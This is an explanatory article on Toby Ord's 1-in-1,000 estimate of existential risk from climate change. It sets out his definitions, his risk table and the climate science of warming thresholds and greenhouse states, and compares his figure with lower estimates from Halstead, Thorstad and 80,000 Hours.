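# Toby Ord's 1-in-1,000 estimate of existential risk from climate change

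## What does the 1-in-1,000 figure claim?

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about dangers that could cut off humanity's future, the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord estimates how likely each danger is to cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His best guess for climate change, given in Table 6.1, is about 1 in 1,000. Later writers sometimes repeat the number without the definition and warnings Ord attached to it, which makes it easy to misread.

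### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning everything that people and their descendants might still achieve. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Ord distinguishes three types: extinction, unrecoverable collapse (humans survive but permanently lose civilisation), and unrecoverable dystopia (civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form). For climate change, the relevant types are extinction and unrecoverable collapse.

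Suppose that warming ruins harvests across the tropics and four billion people die over fifty years from hunger, disease and war. The survivors, mostly in the far north and south, go on farming and keep their libraries, and some centuries later their descendants have cities and laboratories again. That would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. Now suppose that a few million people survive, but heat and exhausted soils never again allow more than scattered villages, and their descendants live this way until the species dies out. That would count as an existential catastrophe even before the extinction, because humanity's potential would already be gone.

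Ord accepts that "new dark ages" for humanity or for the natural world, however terrible, fall outside the book's topic. EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, an encyclopedia-style entry, counts a collapse as existential only if it is global and irreversible. A global collapse from which people recover is a "global catastrophe". So a small number in Table 6.1 is compatible with a large chance of enormous suffering. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), an article based on an interview with Ord, describes disasters that kill billions as probably far more likely than extinction or irreversible collapse.

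The figure covers more than extinction, but it is commonly misread as the probability of extinction alone. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) makes this mistake when it reproduces several of Ord's numbers. The interviewer made it too in a podcast about Ord's book (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*), and Ord replied that he meant extinction, an irrevocable collapse of civilisation, "or something similar". Since extinction is only one of these outcomes, Ord's probability of extinction through climate change can be no higher than 1 in 1,000 and is presumably lower.

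In the same interview, Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, rather than to the moment when people die. With an asteroid, this would be the last day on which a deflection mission could still work. Warming takes a long time to do its full damage, so the distinction matters for climate change. If emissions in this century made a permanent collapse in the 2200s unavoidable, the collapse would count as falling within the hundred years that Table 6.1 covers.

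In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) object to Ord's definition because they consider "potential" fuzzy and undefined. They would rather name what is under threat, either humanity as a whole (extinction risk) or global industrial society (collapse risk). Their objection is fair for borderline cases, since Ord's definition gives no obvious answer for a civilisation that takes fifty thousand years to recover. But a collapse of industrial society followed by recovery would count towards their collapse risk and not towards Ord's figure, so estimates of the two aren't comparable.

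Beard and Kemp also object to asking whether climate change "is" an existential risk, since it will almost certainly act together with other dangers. Ord's figure covers only the direct risk, the chance that climate change itself causes the existential catastrophe. Climate change may also be an existential risk factor. For example, it could make a war between great powers more likely and so raise the total risk indirectly. Ord treats risk factors separately and does not include them in the 1 in 1,000.

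### The rest of Table 6.1

Much of the interest in the climate figure comes from comparing it with the other estimates in Ord's table. Wiblin and colleagues went through most of the table aloud with Ord. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the combined figure for natural risks, with a page reference to Ord's book. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by a researcher writing as MichaelA, gives the remaining rows. These sources agree on the figures they share.

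| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks together (asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars) | 1 in 10,000 |
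| Total | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" artificial intelligence means systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The "other" dangers of human origin include nanotechnology and lasting dystopias.

On these numbers, climate change is ten times as dangerous as all natural risks combined and a hundredth as dangerous as unaligned AI, and it makes up about 0.6 per cent of the total risk. Ord's equal estimates for climate change, nuclear war and other environmental damage are less informative than they look, because he was choosing among round numbers. MichaelA suspected that other environmental damage poses less risk than climate change, but didn't claim to have much of an argument for this.

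The estimates also account for what people will do to reduce the risks. Ord put the total risk at about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly keeps ignoring these dangers, and at 1 in 6 after allowing for likely efforts to reduce them. He was thinking mainly of AI and engineered pandemics when he made that comparison, and he gave no separate business-as-usual figure for climate change. Still, 1 in 1,000 is not an estimate of the risk in a world that has given up on cutting emissions.

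### A probability for something that can happen only once

The probability of some dangers can be estimated from a count. Astronomers know roughly how many large asteroids cross the Earth's path, and Ord cites their result that one at least ten kilometres across hits the planet in about one century out of every 1.5 million. There is no such count for a climate catastrophe that ends civilisation, which has never happened and could happen only once.

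The 1-in-1,000 figure is therefore a degree of belief. Someone who holds it is as confident that the catastrophe will happen as that a blind draw from a bag of a thousand balls will pick out the only red one. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and reach different degrees of belief, and one of them may still have reasoned better. Waiting would not settle their disagreement. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 is 99 per cent confident that humanity will avoid the catastrophe, and Ord is 99.9 per cent confident, so a century without one would hardly favour either estimate.

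Ord gives numbers because phrases such as "a grave risk of human extinction" could mean anything from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, and so add confusion. He cautions that the numbers cannot be precise and are open to revision. In the podcast interview he calls them subjective estimates, which he deliberately kept apart from the scientific results elsewhere in the book, and says he does not expect the book's account of a danger to compel any reader to reach the same number. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four participants in a critical-reading exercise wrote about the chapter, similarly describes the estimates as plausibility judgements informed by intuition, general knowledge and expert opinion.

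The most specific caveat is in the table's caption, which MichaelA quotes. The estimates should show the right order of magnitude, but each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For climate change, that gives a range from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 300. Rounding to the nearest power of ten gives roughly the same margin, since the halfway point between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 316. MichaelA found even this margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and thought the order of magnitude might still be in doubt after all the research was done.

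### From emissions to damage

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord breaks the damage from climate change into three questions: how much carbon humanity will emit, how much warming that carbon will produce, and how much damage that warming will do. He also argues in the talk that the risk has fallen since his book *The Precipice*.

Climate scientists describe possible future emissions with pathways, which are scenarios for greenhouse gases over the century. The best known are the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), of which there were originally four: RCP 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. The number gives the extra heating at the Earth's surface and lower atmosphere in 2100, in watts per square metre, so RCP 8.5 is the highest. Ord describes the four as somewhat arbitrary choices, meant to represent broad possibilities, and notes that many of the direst climate predictions assume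 RCP 8.5. The pathways don't come with probabilities, so anyone estimating the risk has to decide separately how likely each one is.

The link from carbon to warming is climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows when carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million. Each further doubling adds about the same amount again, so that to a good approximation

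warming = climate sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280).

With a sensitivity of 3°C, a concentration of 560 parts per million eventually brings 3°C of warming, and 1,120 parts per million brings 6°C. With a sensitivity of 4.5°C, about 700 parts per million is enough for 6°C. The full warming takes centuries because the oceans warm slowly.

If doubling carbon dioxide changed nothing else, it would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. The rest of the warming comes from feedbacks, which are effects of warming that amplify or counteract it. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and warming changes their amount, location and height, so their net effect is hard to estimate. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, also includes the methane that thawing permafrost might release.

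Feedbacks make the upper end so uncertain because their effects compound. Suppose that each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees through feedbacks. Those *f* degrees cause *f*² more, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) degrees. The sensitivity is then 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*), which is 3°C if *f* is 0.6, 4°C if it is 0.7, and 6°C if it is 0.8. Equal increases in *f* produce larger and larger increases in warming, so a modest error in the physics of clouds can greatly change the top of the range.

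The standard assessment of climate sensitivity comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. When Ord wrote the book, the IPCC held that the sensitivity was "likely" to lie between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three, which leaves up to a one in three chance of a value outside the range. Ord assigns about half of that to the upper side, which makes roughly a 1 in 6 chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. This is a fair reading, though the IPCC's wording does not strictly imply it, because the chance of a value inside the range could be higher than two in three and the remainder need not divide evenly.

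There is no comparable standard measure for damage. Temperature alone is not enough, because the harm also depends on the condition of the societies that experience it. Beard and Kemp suggest that 3°C of warming could be manageable in a world with adaptive technology, trust and close cooperation between states, but catastrophic in a divided world at war.

The answers to the three questions are multiplied together. To use invented numbers rather than Ord's, if extreme warming (about 6°C or more above pre-industrial levels) had a 1 in 20 chance of happening and a 1 in 50 chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, that route would contribute 1 in 1,000. A 1 in 100 chance of extreme warming with a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe would contribute the same. Ord's figure in Table 6.1 already allows for the likelihood that warming stays below that level, so his estimate of the risk in a world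 that did warm so severely would have to be higher than 1 in 1,000. AlterNet blurs this distinction by attaching the 1 in 1,000 to the case in which climate change proves much more severe than many expect.

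## How did Ord get from emissions to extreme warming, and how deadly would it be?

In the 2020 podcast interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord combined two uncertainties to arrive at extreme warming. Humanity might double the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide once or twice, and each doubling might cause 1.5°C to 4.5°C of warming. One doubling at the low end of that range gives 1.5°C, and two at the high end give 9°C.

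Warming at the top of that range would require both high emissions and high sensitivity. Even if two doublings were certain, the chance of warming above 9°C would be about 1 in 6, the same as the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C. Extreme warming requires only the two doublings and a mid-range sensitivity.

Two doublings mean 1,120 parts per million. John Halstead, who did research for the climate section of Ord's book, later wrote a book-length report, *Climate Change & Longtermism*. He is more optimistic than Ord about most of what follows. His report puts the concentration in 2100 at about 900 parts per million on RCP 8.5 (1.7 doublings) and about 550 on RCP 4.5 (just under one). On these figures, the second doubling would not be complete until after 2100 even on the highest pathway, and the full warming would come later still. So 9°C is a level that emissions could eventually lead to,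 not a forecast for 2100.

Ord didn't expect emissions to keep growing as they had, but he thought it impossible to be 99 per cent confident about a question of social science. He imagined a new Cold War in which one superpower finds it useful to emit as much as it can. He also pointed out that a policy "to keep warming below 3°C" usually aims for a median estimate below 3°C. If scientists have underestimated how sensitive the climate is, the same policy could lead to 5°C of warming.

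### Permafrost, clathrates and the 9 to 13°C figure

Warming could also release carbon from natural stores. Ord concentrated on the two largest, permafrost (ground that stays frozen all year) and methane clathrates (an ice-like substance under the sea floor that traps methane). Each holds far more carbon than humanity has emitted so far. Ord reported that scientists expect any large release to be partial or to take many centuries, but he found it hard to put a firm limit on the release.

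According to Halstead, fossil fuels and industry have emitted about 464 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon since the Industrial Revolution, and permafrost holds about 1,000. A commenter on *Climate change and longtermism*, the forum post that presented Halstead's report, objected that the permafrost figure covers only the top three metres of soil. The scientific paper behind that figure puts the known total at 1,330 to 1,580 gigatonnes, with perhaps 400 more in other deep sediments.

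The correction is right, but the speed of release matters more than the size of the store. The IPCC's central estimate is that each degree of warming frees about 18 gigatonnes from permafrost by 2100 (range 3 to 42). At that rate, 6°C would free about 110 gigatonnes, roughly eleven years of present fossil emissions, and add about 0.2°C. The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each degree frees the same amount. As the commenter noted, the IPCC has low confidence in the timing, size and linearity of the release.

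Ord's estimate that clathrates hold about 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon looks too high. Halstead cites a later IPCC estimate of 1,500 to 2,000. Bacteria in the water would also consume most of the methane before it reached the air. No vast release followed the roughly 4°C of warming at the end of the last ice age. Halstead thinks clathrates might become a serious concern above about 10°C of warming, so they would mainly endanger a world already in deep trouble.

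The 9 to 13°C that Ord cites comes from studies that projected the warming in 2300 from burning 5,000 gigatonnes of fossil carbon. He used it as a rough guide to what a different event, a full clathrate release, might do. Halstead's estimate for burning all recoverable fossil fuels is lower, most likely 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

Most of the gap between Ord's 9 to 13°C and Halstead's 7°C comes from how much coal they think people could ever dig up. Halstead argues that much of the world's coal is unrecoverable, and takes 3,000 gigatonnes of carbon as the upper limit. The two writers barely disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon would cause. Ord's range works out at 1.8 to 2.6°C per 1,000 gigatonnes, and Halstead's central figure at 2.3°C. Scaled down to 3,000 gigatonnes, Ord's 9 to 13°C becomes about 5.4 to 7.8°C, which includes Halstead's 7°C.

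Halstead does take seriously one feedback that could add a great deal of heat quickly. In 2019 Schneider and colleagues simulated the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans and found that they broke up at around 1,200 parts per million of CO2, which added 8°C to the roughly 5°C of warming already reached in the simulation. In the real ocean the change would probably take years to decades, and under other assumptions the threshold is as high as 2,200 parts per million. Climate scientists disagree about whether the result is plausible.

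### The runaway greenhouse

Some people fear that the Earth could end up like Venus. Ord began his research hoping to tell readers they didn't need to worry about this.

A planet keeps a steady temperature when it sends as much energy to space as it absorbs from the Sun. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre. If its surface warms, it normally radiates more heat, which restores the balance. Water vapour weakens that response but doesn't remove it, so *f* in the earlier feedback formula stays below 1 and the warming eventually stops.

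In *The Runaway Greenhouse*, Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain how the response can fail. As the surface heats up, more water evaporates, until the air holds so much vapour that heat from the ground can no longer escape directly to space. Only the upper part of the lower atmosphere can then radiate to space. The physics of condensing water fixes the temperature there, however hot the ground becomes, so outgoing radiation reaches a limit. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than this limit, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,100°C, when it begins to emit at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

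On this account, carbon dioxide alone should not be able to start a runaway. It makes the surface hotter for a given amount of outgoing heat, but it adds no sunlight, and the 240 watts per square metre that the Earth absorbs is well below the ceiling. Goldblatt and Watson calculated that the Earth would have to become dark enough to absorb another 45 watts per square metre to reach it. Removing every low cloud would add about 25, and turning all land into dark ocean about 5.

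A year later, Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, recalculated the ceiling with modern data on how water vapour absorbs light. Their estimate was 282 watts, down from 310. The estimate of how much sunlight a steam-filled, cloudless atmosphere would absorb rose from 222 to 294 watts, because the vapour itself absorbs some of the sunlight. Since 294 is more than 282, a steam atmosphere could sustain itself under today's Sun if something pushed the planet into that state.

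The present climate is protected from a runaway greenhouse effect because a moderately warmed Earth emits more energy than it absorbs, and so cools again. Goldblatt and colleagues put this surplus at up to 24 watts per square metre for pre-industrial air and 18 for the high-emissions scenario RCP 8.5 in 2100. They found that the surplus vanished at 30,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, leaving no temperate climate. They concluded that greenhouse gases could "in theory" trigger a runaway but that foreseeable increases would not be enough.

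Their model represented the whole planet as a single column of air. It assumed a humidity and had no clouds, though it used a brighter surface to imitate low ones. Later estimates of the ceiling have stayed close to theirs. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) lists 276 and 293 watts, and *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a range of 280 to 310.

Three-dimensional models, which include winds and dry regions, are more reassuring. Dry air lets heat escape, and *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018) shows that drier low latitudes raise the threshold for a runaway. In *Abrupt climate transition of icy worlds* (2018), the runaway begins at about 1,420 watts of incoming sunlight per square metre in the single-column version of a model and at about 1,500 in the three-dimensional version. The Earth receives about 1,360. In *The evolution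 of habitable climates under the brightening sun* (2015), Wolf and Toon found no runaway in their three-dimensional model even with 21 per cent more sunlight than today.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a good "Nature paper", which he didn't name, had ruled out a runaway at any level of carbon dioxide. He may have meant the 2013 paper, which appeared in *Nature Geoscience*, but it fits his description badly because it treats a runaway as possible "in theory". He added that a single paper can justify only so much confidence. The history of the calculation supports him, since the older numbers stood for over two decades before better data turned an 88-watt margin in the Earth's favour into a 12-watt deficit.

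### The moist greenhouse

Ord was more worried about a moist greenhouse, which is less extreme than a runaway greenhouse. In a moist greenhouse, the planet stabilizes at tens of degrees hotter than today but keeps most of its oceans.

The air about ten to fifteen kilometres up is so cold that nearly all water vapour condenses before it can rise further. When the surface warms, this cold layer moves higher, where the air is thinner, and lets more water through. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that raising the surface from 17°C to 57°C would make the upper atmosphere 21 times as wet. Water there could destroy the ozone layer. Sunlight would also split the water molecules, and their hydrogen would escape to space. Losing the oceans this way would take hundreds of millions of years, and natural processes would remove the extra carbon dioxide long before then, so the danger to people is the heat.

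A moist greenhouse requires only warming, so the argument that the Earth is safe from a runaway greenhouse doesn't apply to it. Goldblatt and Watson cite a 1986 calculation that a moist greenhouse would take somewhat more than 10,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, but they say theory does not rule one out.

Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, found a much lower CO2 threshold. They simulated a planet covered by a shallow ocean, without land, sea ice or seasons. At 770 parts per million of CO2, the planet warmed by 4.6°C and stayed stable. At 1,520, it jumped to a state above 57°C.

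Clouds caused the jump. As the planet warmed, the tropical circulation weakened, and tall storm clouds spread from the equator into regions that had been dry. Their cold tops radiated little heat to space, so the planet warmed further. Above 57°C, the clouds became thick and reflective enough to stop the process. Returning carbon dioxide to 770 parts per million did not restore the earlier climate.

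The threshold of 1,520 parts per million doesn't apply to the Earth, because the simulated planet began about 6°C too warm. Popp and colleagues say that the real Earth would need more carbon dioxide. Their planet warmed by 4.1°C per doubling, so 6°C equals about one and a half doublings, which raises the threshold to roughly 4,200 parts per million. In the less sensitive version of the model they use for comparison, 6°C takes two doublings and the threshold is about 6,100. Simulations of the Earth with that version stayed stable at 4,480 parts per million and became unstable on the way to 8,960. Popp told Halstead that the paper matters more for planets around other stars than for near-future climate change, and that it does not imply a transition at 4,000.

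| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | What happens at this level |
|---|---|
| 550 | RCP 4.5 in 2100 |
| 900 | RCP 8.5 in 2100 |
| 1,200 to 2,200 | Low ocean clouds break up, if Schneider and colleagues are right |
| 1,600 | Result of burning 3,000 gigatonnes of carbon (Halstead) |
| 4,200 to 6,100 | Moist greenhouse, adjusting Popp and colleagues for their warm start |
| Over 10,000 | Moist greenhouse in the 1986 calculation |
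| 30,000 | No temperate climate left (Goldblatt and colleagues) |

Given these numbers, Ord expected neither catastrophe, but he told Fitch, who interviewed him about the book, that the moist greenhouse remained "quite hard to rule out". Estimates for it differ widely and depend on clouds, which models handle badly. He complained that scientists had reassured him about the runaway while leaving open something that was "for all intents and purposes" the same, and for people 40°C of extra warming is indeed little different from several hundred.

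### Where the tipping point lies

Halstead's report gives an average surface temperature of 67°C as the standard threshold for a moist greenhouse, compared with 15°C today. A reader objected in the comments that 67°C is the temperature after the jump to a moist greenhouse, and that the jump could become inevitable after only about 10°C of warming and might take a few decades at most. If so, a moist greenhouse could begin within the next hundred years, and Ord's estimate would be justified. Halstead replied that someone else had raised problems with the same passage and that it needed revision, but still thought Ord's estimate was too high.

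The 67°C figure marks the point where the upper atmosphere becomes wet enough for serious water loss, but in some models abrupt warming begins earlier. In Popp and colleagues' model, the climate became unstable at about 27°C, some 12°C above today's average. Wolf and Toon also found abrupt warming well before serious water loss, which began only with 19 per cent more sunlight. Halstead converts that 19 per cent into 140,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so his figure is also a threshold for water loss, and the dangerous jump in temperature comes before it. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019) likewise distinguishes an early peak in sensitivity, which coincides with a change in cloud cover, from a later peak that marks the moist greenhouse.

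Warming of 10°C would not necessarily tip the real Earth. In the other two models that Popp and colleagues discuss, rapid warming starts at 37 to 42°C, at least 22°C above today's temperature. Only the top of Ord's 9 to 13°C range would reach even the lowest tipping point in any of the models, and Halstead's 7°C falls well short. The objection therefore weakens Halstead's presentation more than his conclusion, unless a feedback such as the loss of low clouds adds enough warming to reach a tipping point.

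### What past climates show

The Earth has been much hotter before without losing its oceans. Ord had hoped this would settle the matter, but it only partly reassured him. The temperature records are unreliable, and the continents were sometimes joined, which changes how the atmosphere behaves. Present warming may also be faster than any before it, but the records can't show this because their measurements are often thousands of years apart. Humans have lived through large swings in climate, but those were between today's temperatures and colder ones.

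Halstead puts more weight on the record of past climates. By his figures, the world was about 17°C warmer than in pre-industrial times during a hot spell 56 million years ago, and 20°C warmer in the middle of the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs. Neither episode led to a runaway or a moist greenhouse. The Sun has brightened since that hot spell, but only enough to add about 0.6°C.

If those temperatures are right, Earth has already passed the point where Popp and colleagues' simulated planet became unstable, and it did not jump to a much hotter state. This is the best evidence against a low tipping point, but it depends on the temperature reconstructions. Goldblatt and colleagues put the warm Eocene, the epoch that began with that hot spell, at only about 10°C above today, just short of the unstable zone. They also point out that past climates can show that certain conditions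 were safe, but not by how much. The record also couldn't include a runaway, because nobody would be here to study it.

The record says less about people. Forests and mammals flourished in hot climates, but none of them depended on wheat and rice.

### Living on a much hotter planet

Ord accepted that about 10°C of warming would make parts of the world too hot for people to survive outdoors, but he doubted that this could end civilisation. Coasts would suffer less, high plateaus such as Tibet would stay cooler, and air conditioning would still work. He looked at models with up to about 20°C of warming and still found substantial habitable areas. He argued that if astronomers discovered a planet with a third of the Earth's land, nobody would conclude that civilisation was impossible there.

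Research on heat supports the first half of this. The body sheds heat largely by evaporating sweat, and in air that is hot and humid enough this fails even for someone resting in the shade. Halstead reports that the main study, by Sherwood and Huber in 2010, found that with 12°C of warming most people would face lethal heat if they lived where they live now. Lethal heat would not reach higher latitudes and altitudes. Work would become difficult over a larger area. Extrapolating from a later study, Halstead suggests that 13°C of warming would make outdoor labour almost impossible in the tropics and cut it by about half in temperate regions.

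Food is a tighter constraint than heat, because areas cool enough for people to live in may still not produce enough food for them. Halstead estimates that 10°C of warming would not bring lethal temperatures for crops in the major producing regions, and that it would take more than 20°C to destroy production there completely. But at about 13°C, much of the tropics and subtropics, where billions of people live, would be too hot for the main crops. New land would become farmable in Canada and Russia. Halstead's best guess is that billions would starve but civilisation would survive, much diminished.

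These estimates only weakly support confidence at 20°C. Few studies of farming go beyond 4.4°C, and a crop's lethal limit overstates how much heat farming can withstand, since harvests can fail long before the plants die. Ord's 20°C is also close to the warming at which Halstead expects the main farming regions to fail. The comparison with a smaller planet shows that a civilisation could exist on the remaining land, but not that ours could move there while its food supply collapsed and its states competed for the same cool ground. Even if ours couldn't, the disaster would be existential under Ord's definition only if the survivors could never recover, and they would have to try in a climate that stayed hot for tens of thousands of years.

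A moist greenhouse would leave almost no such refuge. With an average temperature above 57°C, crops would die nearly everywhere. Ord could imagine a small population surviving in refrigerated settlements, perhaps in Antarctica, but he thought few people would dispute that such a world was an existential risk.

He knew of no mechanism by which lesser warming would wipe out humanity, and his remaining worry was about undiscovered ones. He told Fitch that we can't be more than "maybe 99 percent sure" that humanity would survive a very severe warming event. If the chance of an existential catastrophe in such a world were exactly 1 per cent, very severe warming would need a probability of 1 in 10 to account for his entire 1-in-1,000 estimate.

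## Is 1 in 1,000 too high or too low?

In the 2020 podcast interview, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 1 in 1,000 comes mainly from the chance that warming could end humanity's prospects in some way nobody has yet identified. The number therefore depends largely on how much he trusts the reassuring research on greenhouse states and heat. People who accept all of that research can still think his figure is much too high or much too low.

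### The argument from unknown mechanisms

Ord argues that an unprecedented change to the climate deserves some suspicion even before anyone consults a climate model, since a model includes only the effects its makers have thought of. He imagined humanity at the pearly gates, protesting that its scientists had examined every pathway and found none fatal, though they might have missed one.

Ord's precedent is nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow a nuclear war if soot in the upper atmosphere blocked sunlight. People feared that nuclear weapons could end the world soon after the weapons arrived in 1945, but nobody proposed nuclear winter until 1982–83. The idea came partly from the study of other planets, including dust storms on Mars. Ord thinks scientists could easily have missed it, because the Cold War ended soon afterwards. He also thinks people in the 1950s were right to worry,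 even though they had not found the right mechanism.

Nuclear winter shows that a serious mechanism can escape notice for decades, but it is weaker evidence of how likely a fatal one is. Far more people have studied the effects of warming than were looking for side effects of nuclear war in 1960. And by Ord's account, the researchers now working on nuclear winter don't expect it to cause extinction. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5 per cent, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2 per cent, which gives his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He offered no similar breakdown for climate change.

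In *The Precipice*, Ord says that in cases like this he generally prefers to start from an overall impression of the danger and then adjust it in the light of the science. A sceptic might instead start from a minute probability and raise it only when hard evidence arrives. The starting point matters a great deal when there is little evidence, but with plenty of evidence both methods lead to the same estimate.

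A rough calculation shows how much. If research has found no fatal mechanism, the remaining risk is approximately

first impression × chance that research would have missed a fatal mechanism.

Suppose that scientists would have missed a real way for climate change to cause an existential catastrophe a tenth of the time. Someone whose initial estimate was 1 in 100 should then lower it to about 1 in 1,000, and someone who started at 1 in 10,000 should lower it to about 1 in 100,000. They agree about the science and how thorough it has been, but their estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred.

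Wiblin suggested one concrete mechanism. If warming left only a fifth of the habitable land, the survivors might be too few to support specialised industries such as chip-making, and civilisation could get stuck. Ord answered that the world economy kept growing after the population reached a billion, and that survivors would still know how modern technologies work. He accepted that a population could be too small, since ten people could not rebuild an industrial economy. His co-host Arden Koehler added that a smaller population might be less likely to ever leave the Earth. Ord replied that an event which halved humanity's prospects would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe. His table does not account for such partial losses.

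### The case that it is too high

Halstead starts from known mechanisms and calculates a direct risk far below Ord's 1 in 1,000. *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* quotes the central step, in which he puts the chance that humanity ever burns all recoverable fossil fuels at 1 in 500,000, and the chance that doing so would cause more than 9.6°C of warming at 1 in 6. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 3 million, which he takes as the direct risk of extinction over all time. In *Climate change and longtermism*, he reports that he tried several other models and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 in any of them.

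The calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because it counts every case of warming above 9.6°C as extinction. But it gives no weight to lesser warming, which might cause extinction through an unknown mechanism. The 1 in 500,000 figure is also a remarkably confident estimate of human choices over all time. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the same method would give an extinction risk of 1 in 6,000. That is still well below Ord's figure, so confidence about coal explains only part of the gap.

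Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000. He considers a chain in which damaged harvests in poor countries lead to civil wars and eventually to a war between major powers. He finds it hard to see climate change driving a conflict between the United States and either Russia or China. He finds a conflict between India and Pakistan more plausible, though he thinks other causes matter much more there too. He warns that almost no research exists on many of the quantities in his model.

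The philosopher David Thorstad also thinks Ord's figure is too high. He made it the first case study in "Exaggerating the Risks", a series of blog posts arguing that many estimates of existential risk are inflated. An estimate that appeals to unknown mechanisms is easy to criticize as inflated, since failing to rule something out is not evidence that it will happen. But such an estimate can still be revised, and it should fall as scientists search more thoroughly for a fatal mechanism without finding one.

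80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on choosing careers, also puts the direct risk far below Ord's figure. Its problem profile, *Climate change*, gives less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of temperatures that would directly lead to extinction, and puts climate change's contribution to other existential risks at something like 1 in 10,000. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) repeats the direct figure. An earlier version of the profile was less optimistic, as readers' quotations from it in *Climate change problem profile* show.

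| Estimate | Direct risk | Risk through other dangers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Existential catastrophe, next hundred years |
| Halstead | Below 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | Direct: extinction, over all time. Indirect: existential catastrophe |
| 80,000 Hours, earlier | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | Extinction |
| 80,000 Hours, current | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | Extinction |

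The direct estimates from Ord and 80,000 Hours now differ by a factor of at least a thousand. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Ord also counts a collapse from which humanity never recovers. But 80,000 Hours considers that outcome very unlikely too, so most of the gap must come from how each treats what we don't know.

### Do the unknowns cancel out?

80,000 Hours argues that overlooked effects should mostly cancel out, with one that reduces warming for every one that adds to it. The IPCC's latest estimate of climate sensitivity also combines several independent lines of evidence, which are unlikely to all err in the same direction. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this reasoning becomes less reliable as emissions move further from those the IPCC considered, and that sea level and rainfall are harder to predict than temperature.

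In a forum discussion of the profile, *Climate change*, one reader objected that this stretches the IPCC's claim. The IPCC was explaining why the estimate of climate sensitivity needed no extra allowance for unknowns. It did not extend the claim to warming's possible effects on ecosystems, farming or states, and Ord's unknown mechanisms could lie in any of those.

Errors that cancel on average still make extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that warming follows a bell curve centred on a best guess of 3°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. The chance of warming above 6°C is then about 1 in 740. If unknowns widen the standard deviation to 1.5°C without moving the centre, that chance rises seventeenfold, to about 1 in 44.

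Commenters on *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* used similar reasoning to defend estimates close to Ord's. One put the risk below 1 per cent, because otherwise climate models would show a noticeable chance of extinction-level outcomes, but couldn't confidently go below 0.1 per cent, because the models' assumptions may fail in the extreme cases that matter. Another estimated the risk at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, with most of it coming from the possibility that scientists are wrong about methane clathrates. This commenter also expected the danger to pass within about a century, once technology makes human survival less dependent on the climate.

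Let *q* be the chance that the reassuring research contains a serious error, and *b* the risk of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then at least *q* × *b*, however low the research's own estimate. If *q* is 1 in 10 and *b* is 1 in 100, the total is at least 1 in 1,000. If *b* is instead 1 in 1,000, the minimum falls to 1 in 10,000. To believe the total is 1 in 1,000,000 with the same chance of error, someone would have to put *b* no higher than 1 in 100,000, which is a lot of confidence about a situation in which, by assumption, the experts have misunderstood something important.

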